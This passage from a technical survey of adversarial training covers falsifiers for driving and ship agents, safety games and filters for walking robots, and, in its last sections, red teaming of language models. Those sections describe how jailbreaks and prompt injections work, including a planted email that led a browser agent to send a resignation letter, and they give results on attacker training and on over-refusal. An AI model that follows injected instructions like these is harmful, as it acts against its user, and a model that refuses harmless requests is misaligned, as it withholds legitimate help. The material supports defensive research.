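To separate these causes, an experimenter could change one thing at a time in the braking task. The neural adversary could receive the falsifier's distance score as its reward, or choose the lead car's starting position. The falsifier could receive only the yes-or-no verdict, or use random starting positions. Every version would need the same number of simulated drives, and a new falsifier should attack the trained cars. If the neural adversary caught up with the falsifier when given the distance score, its sparse reward was probably the main handicap. If the falsifier lost most of its lead with random starting positions, its control of the start would explain much of that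 lead.

### Ships that give way but miss their destination

Later work on ships from Althoff's group provides some indirect evidence. Müller and colleagues trained a simulated ship to reach a goal while following international rules for giving way at sea. If another ship stays on a possible collision course for a minute or more, their agent has to make a clear turn within a set time and then remove the risk of collision. The falsifier controlled the other ship's movements but not its starting position, which came from the same distributions as in ordinary training. The agents still followed the rules better, so a falsifier can help without choosing the start. Three search algorithms gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than searching with a graded score. The comparison didn't include a zero-sum adversary, so a neural adversary with the same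 score might have done just as well.

The researchers also required the falsifier to make the other ship obey its own rules, so that any violation would be the trained agent's fault. They used only two ships because with several, the agent could easily have to break one rule to follow another.

An agent that never meets another ship also perfectly follows a rule of the form "if you meet another ship, give way". Müller's group therefore reported compliance in actual encounters separately. The table compares ordinary training with the range for the three falsifiers, in randomly generated traffic.

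| | Ordinary training | Training with a falsifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Had an encounter that required giving way | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Followed the rules in such encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Followed the rules overall | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

The rate of violations within encounters fell by about half. But the ships trained with falsifiers had many more encounters, so the share of all voyages with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. These ships also reached their goal much less often, partly because they made larger evasive turns. The researchers had tuned the learning algorithm for ordinary training and reused those settings with the falsifiers, so some of this decline may be avoidable.

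The advantage was much larger in scenarios that the falsifiers generated, where the ordinary agent followed the rules in 36% of encounters and the others in at least 72%. However, these scenarios came from the falsifiers' training runs, so the comparison favoured the agents trained on them.

### Adding risk to the zero-sum game

An engineer can keep the zero-sum adversary but give disasters more weight in its training. *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019) does this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Two agents share one car. The protagonist drives for ten steps, then the adversary takes full control for one. Progress along the track brings a small reward, while getting stuck or damaging the car brings a penalty of 2.5.

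Each agent has ten estimates of the future reward of an action, from ten branches of its network. The agents choose actions by the adjusted values

$$\hat Q_P = Q_P - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_P), \qquad \hat Q_A = Q_A + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Q_A),$$

where $P$ is the protagonist, $A$ is the adversary and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The variance is high where the ten estimates disagree, so the protagonist avoids such actions and the adversary prefers them. As in Wang's experiments, the adversary joined late. When it was present from the start, the protagonist never managed to earn any reward.

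The table shows the average penalty per episode for getting stuck or damaged, at the best result each method reached.

| Trained with | No disturbance | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance, single estimate | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Random actions, risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Zero-sum adversary, no risk term | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Zero-sum adversary, risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

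Adding the risk term to zero-sum training reduced the penalty under attack from 1.0 to 0.1, or from roughly one accident every two or three episodes to one in 25. The term helped much less when the car had trained with random actions, so the protection seems to depend on both the term and the adversary.

Disagreement between estimates is only a rough measure of danger. If all ten miss the same hazard, they agree and the variance is low. Wang and colleagues couldn't include this zero-sum method, which was designed for rare disasters, in their braking test because it works with a short list of possible actions and their cars had continuous control of acceleration.

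### When the other cars drive implausibly

A lead car on a straight road can do little except speed up and brake. In richer traffic, an adversary has more ways to cause a crash, many of them unrealistic. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) complain in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* that zero-sum traffic may rush into the opposite lane to hit the trained car, ignoring rules that the trained car has to obey. Such crashes are poor evidence of how the car would do on a real road, and training on many of them may make it too cautious in ordinary traffic.

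Some researchers respond by giving the adversary other goals, such as reaching its own destination. Zhang and colleagues kept the zero-sum reward but restricted what the adversary controls. They first trained a traffic flow in which every car knew how selfish or cooperative the others were. They then froze the cars' driving skills and let the adversary change only that information. Cars could misjudge each other, but they still drove as they had learned. Over 192,000 test episodes, an agent trained in this traffic did better than the agents it was compared with in almost all kinds of traffic it had not encountered before.

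Researchers can also measure recklessness directly. *WorldOcc* (2026) describes a traffic simulator with a learned adversary and reports how often the adversary's cars left the road or came into conflict with anything other than the car under test. Both rates stayed close to those of a scripted aggressive driver, although the learned adversary was more dangerous to the tested car, so the added danger did not come just from wilder driving. This standard is lenient, since an aggressive script may itself drive worse than most people.

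### ADV-0: a game tied to recorded traffic

In March 2026, Nie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, introduced ADV-0, which keeps the zero-sum game but penalises the adversary for departing from normal driving. The adversary starts as a model of how cars move in recorded traffic. If $p_{\text{ref}}(Y)$ is the probability that this model gives to another car's path $Y$, and $J(Y)$ is the trained agent's return when it meets that path, the ideal adversary chooses paths with probability

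$$p(Y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much harm a path must do to make up for being implausible. A path that is 1,000 times rarer in normal traffic than another has to lower the agent's return by an extra $6.9\tau$ for the adversary to be equally likely to choose it. The adversary overwhelmed the agent early in training when the temperature was very low, and produced little more than random traffic when it was high.

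The traffic model proposes several paths for a scene, and a quick calculation estimates which would harm the current driving agent most. The model then learns from pairs of these paths to prefer the more harmful one, much as language models learn from human preferences between two answers. The agent trains against the updated traffic, and the cycle repeats.

Wang's group saw the pursuit of low reward as a flaw in zero-sum training, but Nie and colleagues see it as an advantage. Their adversary also finds scenes where the agent stalls at a junction or leaves its route, which a search for collisions would miss. An operator would want to know about those failures too, as long as the adversary doesn't find fewer crashes as a result.

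The crash results suggest that it doesn't. Nie's group trained agents with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. One rival method, *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), repeatedly turns recorded scenes into dangerous ones during training. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a crash.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's attacks | Average of all five tests |
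|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0 with a fixed traffic model | 16.7% | 31.7% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 24.0% |

ADV-0 reduced crashes both in recorded traffic and under attack, and its agents completed more of their routes. The version with a fixed traffic model did slightly better than CAT, which Nie's group attribute to choosing attacks by the agent's own reward. Wang's cruise-control result suggests the opposite, but the gap between this version and CAT is only about two percentage points, and neither study tested the same adversary with both objectives.

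These agents still drive poorly. They crash in one of every six recorded scenes, which would be unacceptable on a road even if some of those crashes happened because the recorded cars could not react. Making an attack plausible also weakens it. The rule-based attack made ordinary reinforcement-learning agents crash in 70% of scenes, while ADV-0 made them crash in only 41%, although ADV-0 was better for training.

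Some of the benefit carried over to rare situations in real recordings, such as near-collisions and very hard braking. When the surrounding traffic could react, agents trained only on recorded traffic had a near miss in 90% of these scenes, compared with 83% for agents trained with CAT and 63% for those trained with ADV-0. ADV-0 also reduced crashes by about a quarter in two planners that had learned from recorded driving, but it made them somewhat less efficient.

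Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game converges to a Nash equilibrium. They also derive a lower limit on the agent's return in real traffic, which is its return against the adversary minus

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the adversary and the recorded-traffic model. In practice, this guarantees very little. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.01, the formula subtracts 14 times the largest possible return. The limit becomes informative only if the adversary drives almost exactly like normal traffic, so the case for ADV-0 rests on its test results.

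*World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that uses one round of attack and repair instead of a repeated cycle. It first trains an adversary against a fixed driving planner, limiting how many cars may attack together. It then freezes the adversary and trains the planner against it, while keeping the planner close to its normal driving style. This avoids the instability of two networks changing at the same time, and the planner performed competitively in both ordinary and difficult traffic. In the humanoid and Go experiments, however, a single round left agents open to the next adversary.

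## Zero-sum games played over safety instead of reward

Wang, Nair and Althoff used a falsifier that scored each drive by how close it came to breaking a rule, but the car still learned from an ordinary reward. In a safety game, the protagonist and adversary train together as in RARL, but their score measures how close the robot comes to crossing a safety limit, so they compete over whether it ever does.

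### The worst moment instead of the total

Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest wall. It is negative when the robot has broken the rule. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, define the value of the game from a starting state $x_0$ as

$$V(x_0) = \max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, g(x_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the robot's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's. RARL adds up rewards over time, whereas this formula keeps only the lowest margin. If the value is zero or more, some policy keeps the robot safe forever, whatever the adversary does within its limits. The states with this property form the safe set.

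In a hypothetical example, a walking robot's safety margin is the height of its torso, in centimetres, above the lowest safe height.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble | 9 | −1 | 7 | 15 | −1 |
| Crouch | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the total prefers to stumble, even though this breaks the safety limit, while one that maximises the lowest margin prefers to crouch. The adversary's choice also depends on which quantity is used. Suppose one push makes the robot stumble and another makes it crouch. An adversary that minimises the total picks the second push, so the robot never practises against the push that makes it stumble. A penalty of more than 7 for stumbling would give crouching the higher total here, but on a longer walk the robot would have more steps in which to offset the penalty.

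The learning algorithm works backwards from later states. In the stumble, step 2 has a value of −1, and step 1 inherits it because nothing that happens later can raise a minimum. To make repeated updates converge, researchers use a discounted version. Along a fixed trajectory it is

$$V(x_t) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x_t) + \gamma \min\{g(x_t),\, V(x_{t+1})\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, step 1 of the stumble scores 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, which counts as safe even though the fall is one step away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it scores −0.9, so the discount factor has to be close to 1.

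Engineers can solve such games almost exactly on a grid of states, but only for systems with up to five or six variables. A four-legged robot has 36, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁶ points. Neural networks make it feasible to solve games this large, but only approximately.

### One adversary for reward and another for safety

A robot also has a task to do, and the disturbance that most reduces its reward may not be the most dangerous one, as with the drone's headwind and gust. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) therefore train two pairs of policies together. One pair, a safety policy and a safety adversary, competes over the lowest margin, while the other, a task policy and a performance adversary, competes over reward.

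The safety pair limits what the task policy may do. Let $Q_h(x,u,a)$ be the lowest margin that follows if the robot takes action $u$, the adversary takes action $a$, and the safety pair then takes over. Inside the safe set, the task policy may use only actions for which

$$\min_a Q_h(x,u,a) \ge 0.$$

Among these, it seeks the highest reward against the performance adversary. Outside the safe set, it copies the safety policy, because a worst-case adversary could force a violation anyway.

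Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to optimal ones. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic transitions, and exactly computed values. Their practical algorithm, DRAC, uses neural networks and replaces the strict limit on actions with a learned penalty, so the proof doesn't cover it.

The tests of DRAC used a pole on a cart, a racing car and a two-legged walker, with five training runs each. The adversary could push the cart with up to half the controller's force, and its actions on the car could be up to a quarter as large as the controller's. Only DRAC and a version without the performance adversary stayed safe with no attack, under attacks on safety and under attacks on reward. That version stayed safe under attacks on reward even though it had not been trained against them, but it earned considerably less reward than DRAC.

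The baselines included a version of RARL that received a bonus whenever it broke no safety rule. It violated the rules heavily, even without an attack. The tests of AdvEx-RL lacked a similar comparison. RARL's result suggests that adding safety to the reward of a zero-sum game may not be enough, though a different bonus might have worked better. DRAC had also trained with the attackers used in the tests, so the tests favoured it and don't show how it would do against a new adversary.

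### Bounds on violations during learning

Li and colleagues' proof describes where training ends up, but a robot that learns in the real world can also do damage along the way. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, bound the violations during learning. Their agent doesn't know how the environment responds to its own actions and the adversary's, and has to learn this from experience. It aims for the highest worst-case reward, subject to

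$$\min_{\nu} J_u(\mu,\nu) \ge b,$$

where $J_u$ is the expected total of a safety score over an episode and $b$ is the required total.

In each episode, the algorithm picks a policy for the agent using the most favourable model that fits the data so far, which encourages exploration. It picks the adversary's policy using the least favourable one. Ganguly and colleagues then bound two sums over $T$ episodes. One is regret, the gap between the best policy's worst-case return and that of the policy the agent used. The other is the shortfall below $b$. Apart from constants, both are at most

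$$\beta_T^H\, C^H H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C$ depends on how sharply small changes can alter the outcome, $\beta_T$ reflects the model's uncertainty and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the environment is to learn. If $\beta_T^H\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret and shortfall per episode approach zero.

Violations can still continue under this bound. If the total shortfall grew like $\sqrt{T}$, it would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000. The bound also becomes useless for long episodes. With $C = 2$, the factor $C^H$ is about 1,000 for 10 steps and 10³⁰ for 100. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and policies, and a model with reliable uncertainty estimates.

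A safe episode can't offset an unsafe one in this sum, so the bound is stricter than many earlier ones. But within an episode the safety score is a total, so safe steps can offset dangerous ones. If the walking example required a total of 10, the stumble would pass and the crouch would fail. The bound also measures the shortfall against the adversary the algorithm played, which may not be the most harmful one.

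In tests with a pole on a cart, the method stayed below its cost limit of 30, while the same approach without a safety constraint exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes and stayed above it. With a pendulum, the unconstrained method earned more reward but stayed unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues call their work the first on safety-constrained learning against an explicit adversary, but DRAC came three years earlier. Their new contribution is the pair of bounds. In related theory, such as *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (2026), the adversary sets the agent's losses instead of interfering with its movements.

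### Checking every disturbance at once

To get a guarantee, Hsu and colleagues instead treat the trained safety policy as untrustworthy and check its plans while the robot is running.

ISAACS updates the adversary more often than the safety policy. It also keeps a leaderboard of the best past policies on each side and draws the safety policy's opponents from it, so that the policy doesn't overfit to one adversary. The experiments used a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to solve the game on a grid of 91 million points for comparison. Against the worst disturbance, the learned safety policy failed from 10.4% of the states from which the grid solution stayed safe.

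The learned adversary had gaps too. Of the states from which the safety policy really could fail, 12% looked safe in simulations against that adversary. Hsu and colleagues therefore don't rely on it in their main filter. When the task policy proposes an action, the filter does the following:

1. Simulate the proposed action and then the safety policy, without any disturbance.
2. Around each simulated state, compute a region that contains every state the car could reach under any allowed disturbance, assuming that a simple controller steers it back towards the plan.
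3. Allow the action if none of these regions touches an obstacle or the edge of the road. Otherwise, follow the last plan that passed.

If the starting state passes the check, the car stays safe for at least one step longer than the plan. If the plan also ends somewhere that a known controller can keep the car safe, such as at a standstill, the car stays safe indefinitely. This guarantee holds even if the safety policy is poor, because a poor policy only makes more plans fail the check. But it requires correct equations of motion, a true limit on the disturbances and a limit on the errors from simplifying the equations. In the experiments, Hsu and colleagues accounted for those errors approximately, by enlarging the disturbance limit by 5%.

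Hsu and colleagues tested the filters from 395 starting states where the task policy would have crashed but the safety policy could have avoided it. With 50-step plans, the filter prevented every crash. A simpler filter that simulated only the learned adversary prevented 99%, and one that relied on the critic's estimate prevented 94%. The critic-based filter also reached 100% when it required a small positive margin, but without a guarantee. By the $3/n$ rule, 395 runs without a crash rule out only failure rates above about 0.8%, so the test alone could not have established the guarantee that the proof provides.

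The drawback is that this filter is overly cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it stepped in about five times as often as an ideal one.

### Simulated matches on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a less cautious filter for four-legged robots, so they returned to simulating a single match against the learned adversary, which can push anywhere on the robot's torso with up to 50 newtons of force. About 3.5 times a second, a computer simulates the next three seconds. In the simulation, the task policy acts first and the safety policy then takes over, while the adversary pushes throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a stable crouch without falling, the task policy keeps control of the real robot. Otherwise, the safety policy takes control.

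Requiring the crouch was important because safety policies trained only to avoid falling overreacted and flipped the robot over. A filter that checked only for falls also missed those that would happen just after its short simulation ended. In simulated tests, the filter that required a crouch prevented every fall even when it looked only ten steps ahead, though it intervened more often. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) studies a robot that has to jump a 25 cm gap. A filter that only requires the robot to reach the far side may let it fall on landing, so the method also requires it to stay safe afterwards. This significantly raised the success rate.

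If the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall proves that some allowed push would defeat the safety policy after the proposed action. A simulated success is weaker evidence, because a better adversary might have made the robot fall. Nguyen and colleagues therefore say that the filter should not be the only safeguard on a robot whose failure would be catastrophic.

They tested it on a real robot, the Ghost Robotics S40, by pulling it with a rope and by making it cross sloping, uneven ground it had not trained on. The times are averages for successful crossings.

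| | Pulling runs without a fall | Pulls withstood | Ground crossings without a fall | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Filter using the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Simulated matches | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

The weakest pull that defeated the new filter peaked at 52.7 newtons, just over the limit used in training. With the filter, the robot took two and a half times as long to cross the uneven ground as it did without one. The tests were also small, and ten crossings without a fall rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

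On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter survived 8 of 10 runs and the manufacturer's walking controller survived 7. Both survived every run in which the pulls stayed below 50 newtons, so the filter's advantage over a good existing controller was modest.

Co-training seemed to produce a better safety policy than training on random disturbances. Held on a rope, the S40 withstood at least 100 newtons from every direction tested with the co-trained policy, and between 43 and 72 newtons with a policy trained on random disturbances. Chen and colleagues found that random variation worked best for handling changes in a robot's physics, but the worst push depends on both where and how the force acts, and random sampling rarely produces it.

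The weak point is still the learned adversary. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) try to improve it with a training method that provably converges to a local minimax solution, where neither side can gain from a small change to its policy after allowing for any response the game gives the other side. A better solution may exist further away. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this method to build a safety filter for each robot in a physical contest before the robots learn to play.

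All of these filters also depend on a good model of the robot and its surroundings. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a safety filter inside a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next, instead of a hand-built simulator. The adversary alters the predictions, and training stops following a predicted future once it strays too far from the recorded data. The approach can therefore be used where no simulator exists, but the game may leave out dangers that the data doesn't contain.

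### A new adversary against the finished filter

Nguyen and colleagues then froze each controller and trained a new adversary to make it fall. They ran 1,000 simulated matches for each pairing, from the same starting states. The table gives the share of matches without a fall.

| | Random pushes | Adversary trained against this controller | Adversary trained against the simulated-match filter |
|---|---|---|---|
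| Task policy alone | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety policy alone | 88% | 37% | 17% |
| Filter using the critic | 86% | 44% | 10% |
| Simulated matches | 84% | 3% | 3% |

The filter that did best on the real robot did worst against the attacker trained against it. One likely reason is that the attacker learned pushes that the filter's simulated adversary never makes, so the filter left the task policy in control for too long. Testing only with random pushes would have shown almost no difference among the three safety methods.

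The new adversary had the same goal as the one used in training, which was to make the robot fall. It differed in that the robot's controller no longer learned. Pinto and colleagues had made the same switch with adversaries that sought low reward. The two choices are therefore independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations:

| | Adversary lowers reward | Adversary seeks a safety violation |
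|---|---|---|
| Target learns at the same time | Pinto and colleagues' training | Hsu and colleagues' training |
| Target is frozen | Pinto and colleagues' final test | Nguyen and colleagues' final test |

DRAC uses both kinds of adversary in a single training run.

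## Language models attacked as fixed targets and trained with their attackers

Researchers have used adversaries against language models in the same ways as against robots. A language model's state is the text it has received so far, and its policy gives a probability to every possible reply. The adversary, usually called the attacker, is a second language model that writes text for the target to read. Like the humanoid that beat a runner by lying on the ground, it affects its victim only through what the victim observes.

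Developers worry particularly about two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model complies when it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent doing a legitimate task reads the instruction and follows it. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find such failures.

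### Attackers that repeat themselves

In one-sided red teaming, the target stays fixed. The attacker writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge, usually a third language model, decides whether the reply is a failure. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours a single attack. Suppose one attack works 60% of the time and a very different one works 50% of the time. An attacker that always uses the first earns 0.6 on average, and using the second at all lowers that average. The tester would want to know about both, since fixing one weakness may leave the other open.

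A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), does not correct this. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same request. Each attack's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attacks succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so four near-copies of one trick score as well as four different tricks. If all 16 succeed, every score is zero, so the scores do not push the attacker back towards variety.

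Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ideal attacker then chooses each attack with probability proportional to $p_0\,e^{s/\beta}$, where $p_0$ is the attack's original probability, $s$ is its success rate and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. ADV-0's traffic model had the same form. With $\beta = 0.02$, if one attack's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150.

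Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender increasingly began its attacks with the same four words. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 percentage points more often than others midway through training and 13 points more often near the end, when that opening accounted for at least 80% of attacks. Some of that advantage may come from practice, since an attacker may get better at an attack by repeating it.

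An engineer can respond by rewarding the attacker for novelty as well as success. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes one such method, which Beutel and other OpenAI researchers published in 2024. A capable model first brainstorms many different attack goals, and the attacker then earns more reward for attacks that differ from its past ones. According to OpenAI, earlier automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that didn't work.

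A novelty bonus given regardless of success would encourage novel attacks that fail. One solution is to give the bonus only when an attack succeeds. With a bonus of 0.2 for a success that differs from the previous attack, alternating between the two attacks in the example gives an average reward of 0.55 + 0.11 = 0.66, more than repeating the better one.

The engineer also has to decide what counts as a different attack. In Tava's experiments, attacks on the same request shared few three-word phrases throughout, even as their spread in meaning fell by about half in some runs. A bonus for new phrasing would not have captured this loss of variety. Tava measured meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

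### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes training an attacker against a commercial product. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that work on this agent.

Before committing to an attack, the attacker can try it in a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the proposed injection and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise its text and retry several times. This feedback gives the attacker much more information than a single success or failure would. Outside attackers don't have the same feedback because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning.

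The attacker found ways to steer the agent into harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

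OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, mainly against attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also helped the company improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. An adversary's findings can therefore be useful even when retraining doesn't remove the weakness.

The announcement is evidence that the attacker found real failures, but it gives no failure rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI expects to repeat the process and thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

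### A game with a safe fallback

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that repairing a model after each attack leaves it a step behind the attacker. Their method, Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025, trains the attacker and defender together.

The attacker sends a prompt $x$, and the defender reads it and gives a reply $y$. A judge scores the exchange as $r(x,y)$. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. A plain refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The two players compete over

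$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker's policy and $\pi_D$ the defender's. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Liu and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt. By always sending that prompt, the attacker could hold the score at −1.
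2. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the equilibrium score is −1.
3. The defender could instead refuse everything and score 0. It would gain by changing its policy alone, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

The defender's ability to refuse does most of the work here. Flying Slow gave the delivery drone a similar guarantee, whatever the weather.

#### What the theorem takes for granted

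"Safe" in this theorem means safe according to the judge. If the judge misses some kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for exposing it and the defender has no incentive to avoid it.

The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but a language model normally samples from many. For a sampling defender, the same argument shows only that its average score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose the defender answers some prompt helpfully 60% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, scoring -1. Its average is 0.2, so an attacker that can hold the score at 0 with another prompt has no reason to send this one. The players can therefore be at an exact equilibrium even though 40% of the defender's replies to that prompt would be unsafe.

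Training may not reach an equilibrium, since co-trained players can cycle or get stuck. If each player could still gain up to 0.05 by changing its policy, the defender's average on some prompts could be as low as −0.1.

Liu and colleagues' actual reward has two parts. One penalises the defender for harmful replies, and the other rewards it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of both, so the game is still zero-sum. If the harm penalty carries more weight than the refusal reward, refusing everything still works as a fallback, because it scores above zero and every unsafe reply scores below zero.

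Two further reward terms keep the game from being zero-sum. Both players earn a bonus for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for preserving the meaning of the request it rewrites. The defender loses nothing when the attacker collects these bonuses. If the attacker would lose more in bonuses by switching to a damaging prompt than it would gain from the defender's failure, it won't switch, and the first step of the proof no longer works.

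Liu and colleagues therefore reinterpret the extra terms as approximate rules about which policies each player may use. They argue that within those rules the game is zero-sum and the theorem still holds. But one of the rules forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refuse policy that the proof depends on. The proof would instead need a fallback policy that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, and a defender that could do that would already have solved much of the problem.

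### What co-training added to ordinary safety training

In the experiments, one network plays both roles, starting from 26,000 requests, half of them harmful. As the attacker, it rewrites half of the harmful requests to disguise them and half of the harmless ones to make them look suspicious. The attacker can therefore win by provoking a needless refusal, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

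The table compares the original models with versions trained on fixed attacks and versions trained with an attacker. Both kinds of training also included ordinary conversations to keep the models generally useful. WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest are collections of test prompts. The chat score is the percentage of comparisons a model won against a stronger reference model.

| | Qwen 14B, original | Fixed attacks | Co-trained | Llama 8B, original | Fixed attacks | Co-trained |
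|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to disguised requests, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Harmful replies to disguised requests, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 23.7% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 98.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Chat score | 36.9 | 35.5 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 22.6 | 21.4 |
| Prompts with all instructions followed | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 69.3% |

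Co-training made both models safer than training against fixed attacks did, but the fixed attacks accounted for most of the improvement. They produced about 42 of the 46 percentage points by which Llama improved on WildJailbreak. Both models also became worse at following detailed instructions under either method.

The paper's abstract reports safety improvements of up to 95%. Llama's rate of harmful replies to plain harmful requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a reduction close to that figure. Co-training helped less against an adaptive attacker that planned conversations over several turns. Its success rate on 50 harmful requests was 76% against the original Qwen 14B and 66% against the co-trained version.

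Without ordinary conversations in training, the co-trained Qwen 14B's chat score dropped to 21.0, and the score of the version trained on fixed attacks dropped to 22.5. Since both scores dropped, the loss seems to have come from reinforcement learning focused on safety rather than from the learning attacker. In another variant, where the players could not reason privately before writing, Llama answered only 53% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious.

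### A game in which both sides can lose

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the game between attacker and defender shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker needs only to lower the defender's score, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. Training the defender to avoid gibberish does little to prevent harmful replies.

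AdvGame, a method that appeared in December 2025, rewards the attacker for making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one with loosely related safe information. Gibberish brings the attacker little reward in either case.

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in other ways too. It trains two separate networks, because Paulus and colleagues think a model that can write harmful attacks can't also be a safe defender. Its judge picks the better of two replies, which is often easier than scoring each one consistently. AdvGame also generates training text with a running average of each network's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes.

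In Paulus and colleagues' own tests, AdvGame was usually much safer than Self-RedTeam. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are sets of harmful requests that include jailbreaks.

| | Qwen 7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
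| Harmful replies, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |
| Score on difficult chat tasks | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

The main drawback was over-refusal. Llama trained with AdvGame failed to answer almost a third of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak but did well on those in XSTest, so a single test of over-refusal can be misleading.

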